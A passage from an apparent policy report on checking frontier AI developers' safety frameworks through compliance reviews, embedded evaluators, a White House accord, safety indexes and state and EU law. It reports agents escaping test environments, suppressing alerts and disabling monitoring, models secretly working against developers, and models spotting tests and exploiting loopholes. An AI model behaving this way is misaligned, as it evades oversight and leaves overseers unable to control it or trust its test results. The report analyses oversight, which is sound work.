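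|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete participation | Strong | No | None of the five Chinese companies that Stelling and colleagues listed had published a framework by spring 2026. |
| A measure close to the outcome | Strong | No | No framework sets a measurable target for protection against misuse. |
| Data checked by outsiders | Moderate | Partly | Evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies negotiated. |
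| Peers whose opinion matters | Moderate | Partly | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, but companies have also cited rivals as a reason to relax their rules. |
| The means to improve | Moderate | Partly | Developers have money and skilled staff, but nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. |
| A credible regulatory threat | Moderate | Partly | California can fine developers, while the White House prefers self-policing. |
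| Clear and regular publication | Moderate for effort, weak for results | Partly | The AI Safety Index appears regularly, but its indicators and judges change. |
| A standard that members cannot quietly loosen | Weak | No | Four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pause pledges. |

Developers do not fully meet any of the conditions, and they fail both of the conditions that have strong support. They do better on the conditions they can meet by giving outsiders access, and most of the recent activity has been on these.

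### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could still pass, because a compliance review does not assess whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster.

The company and the reviewer first agree on what the reviewer may see. Organisation charts and published policies show how the company intends to govern itself, and internal reports show how it plans to do so in practice. Staff interviews help establish whether staff follow the plan. The reviewer might also examine the monitoring systems and the code.

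Next, the reviewer turns the framework into a list of controls and looks for evidence of each. Naver's testing schedule, for example, depends partly on how fast its models improve, so a reviewer could check the dates of its test reports and ask engineers how quickly performance had grown between them. xAI's vague statement about its information security gives a reviewer very little to check. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing commitments this vague could become a box-ticking exercise. They suggest reviewers list every commitment that needs clearer wording.

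After that, the company decides what to publish and how to respond. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four biggest accounting firms | The accountants and an AI evaluation firm | The accountants and specialists in each subject |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Those documents, internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus operational and technical evidence |
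| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be of little use to outsiders, who would learn only that a review had happened. The company could go ahead with a release whatever the reviewer had found. The more ambitious version would at least make a bad result embarrassing for the company.

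Accounting firms appear in all three versions because they know how to carry out reviews and keep secrets, but they know much less about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, understand advanced AI but had no experience of compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025.

#### Costs and risks

A review takes managers' and lawyers' time and involves fees. Some of this time and expense is the same for a small company as for a large one, so it could be a serious burden for a small developer.

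Reviewers might also leak information that helps someone steal a model or attack the company's systems. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count is not specific to reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how often a review would lead to a leak. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping documents in a supervised room and recording which files each reviewer opens.

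A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or because a delayed release could cost them money. The company's lawyers worry that a report showing that managers knew about a danger and ignored it could help someone sue. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protection would help with the employees' fears but do little to reassure the lawyers.

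Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, mainly because research in other fields finds that people perform better when they expect an audit. This is plausible, but that research was not done on AI companies. The history of Responsible Care suggests that the benefit of reviews will depend heavily on what the framework promises.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

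Anthropic was the first to give this access. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun to do so for a team from METR, a non-profit, which would publish its own risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was redacted.

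Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval before publishing.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer depends on knowing what to ask, and someone who works on site is more likely to come across a problem that nobody outside had thought of.

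#### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of its monitoring.
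- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor training.

The first assessments are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

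Critics argued that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

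Apollo's rules on publication are better than its rules on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

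Both companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator whose access ends after a few months needs the company's goodwill to return. METR reduces one conflict of interest by refusing payment for risk assessments, although it acknowledges that companies give it free use of their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main readers of its findings are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

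Using the evaluators is better than having companies assess themselves. But the four assessments at OpenAI cover particular risks and safeguards. None has the stated purpose of checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, so they cannot replace a compliance review.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six have a safety framework. Amazon and Microsoft also have one but are not on the list.

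Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the one-page accord as voluntary and reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Companies promised internal controls to stop model behavior such as hacking into other systems, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. They also promised an independent external auditor and board oversight.

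For two months, the accord had few public deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set more, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

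The accord's announced deadlines are for hiring people, writing standards and holding meetings. A company could meet all of them without its models becoming any safer. None of them requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, so the accord may create little reputational pressure. The auditor's independence will depend on terms that each company negotiates for itself.

The accord has probably had some effect already. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman's promise of evaluators came more than two weeks before he signed the accord, so the accord cannot have been the original reason for it. The accord may have made that promise harder to drop, or given OpenAI an easier promise to meet. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the framework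 binding. If companies believe that, the threat may influence them more than the accord's own terms.

### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can test a model that is already on sale without permission. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Including harmless requests matters because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when a user tries common tricks to get around their refusals.

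This is closer to an outcome than anything in a framework, and it applies the same test to every model, including those from companies that have made no commitments. Another new tracker, described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. Openly downloadable models did worst.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the first version of its Safety Index leaves out a lot. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis has left harmful use of outside software tools, theft of models and flattery of users for later. Developers could also train their models on the four public tests, which would raise scores without necessarily making the models safer.

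A good score would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. The agents in that attack were running on experimental models during OpenAI's own tests. The index measures how a released model responds to a harmful request, so it doesn't cover what happens before release or what an agent does on its own initiative.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. AI testers therefore have to worry about the model distorting the results, as well as about staff altering records, as inspectors did in the health service.

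### Where "voluntary" no longer fits

California's SB 53 is the first American law on developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Developers must publish a framework and keep it current, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. O'Melveny, another law firm, adds that they must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially changed model. Large developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in that report, and regularly tell the state's emergency services office about risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

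In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cyber risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could only complain, because only the attorney general can seek penalties.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

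In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, but the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California.

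Publishing a framework is therefore mandatory for large developers in these places, but much of its content is still voluntary, including most thresholds and any promise to pause. Giving evaluators access and signing the White House accord are also voluntary.

#### California's case against OpenAI

A safety promise can have legal consequences even if no AI law requires it. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues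 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on this, and the two figures may count different things. If they are comparable, the public knew about only about a third of the incidents. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, which none of the embedded evaluators has the power to do.

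The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The lawsuit makes the regulatory threat more credible, but it could also lead lawyers to advise companies to keep fewer records and tell reviewers as little as possible. That would weaken the outside checks that developers have just begun to accept.

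### How far the comparison with hospitals and factories holds

Hospitals treat enough patients for evaluators to count deaths and infections, but evaluators can't judge AI developers by counting catastrophes. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about 99%, so their records would probably look the same even though the first is ten times as dangerous. A clean decade would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%.

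The small number of developers makes evaluation harder, but it could strengthen reputational pressure, since executives know one another and follow each other's announcements. It also gives each company more reason to head off regulation, as in the decision rule's example of a sector with five members.

Competition is a greater obstacle. An AI developer that delays a model for two months may lose customers and staff to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a hospital that spends money on preventing infections seldom loses patients to a less careful hospital nearby. This risk raises C, the cost of improving, most when competitors are about to release something similar.

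AI also changes faster than most benchmarks. OpenAI's first model rated Critical for cyber risk came about seven months after its first rated High. A developer whose compliance is reviewed every 12 months could pass both thresholds between reviews. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews that follow particular events. A review whenever a model crosses a threshold would suit AI better than one on a fixed date.

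#### The nuclear reply

Nuclear power also had few operators and very rare disasters, yet the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations seems to have made American plants safer. Its inspectors could recognise a badly run plant without waiting for a meltdown, by comparing how staff worked with good practice elsewhere.

AI evaluators could do something similar with smaller failures, such as agents that leave their test environment or interfere with monitoring. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. More than 80 incidents at one company would be enough to compare one year with the next, which is not possible with catastrophes.

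This is a good reply to the objection about rare events, but such a count would be easy to misread. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a low count could reflect poor monitoring. Companies would need a shared definition of an incident, and outsiders would have to check the logs and adjust for how much each company uses its agents. It is also unclear how well these failures predict a catastrophe. AI researchers can't explain how an escaped agent might lead to mass deaths as reliably as engineers can trace how a faulty valve might lead to a meltdown.

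The reply works less well for competition and enforcement. Nuclear operators competed less than AI companies do, and a powerful federal regulator backed their inspectors. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict AI models on national security grounds. But none of the accord's announced deadlines gives a company's auditor a way to call on that power, and an auditor whom the company ignores may have no one else to appeal to.
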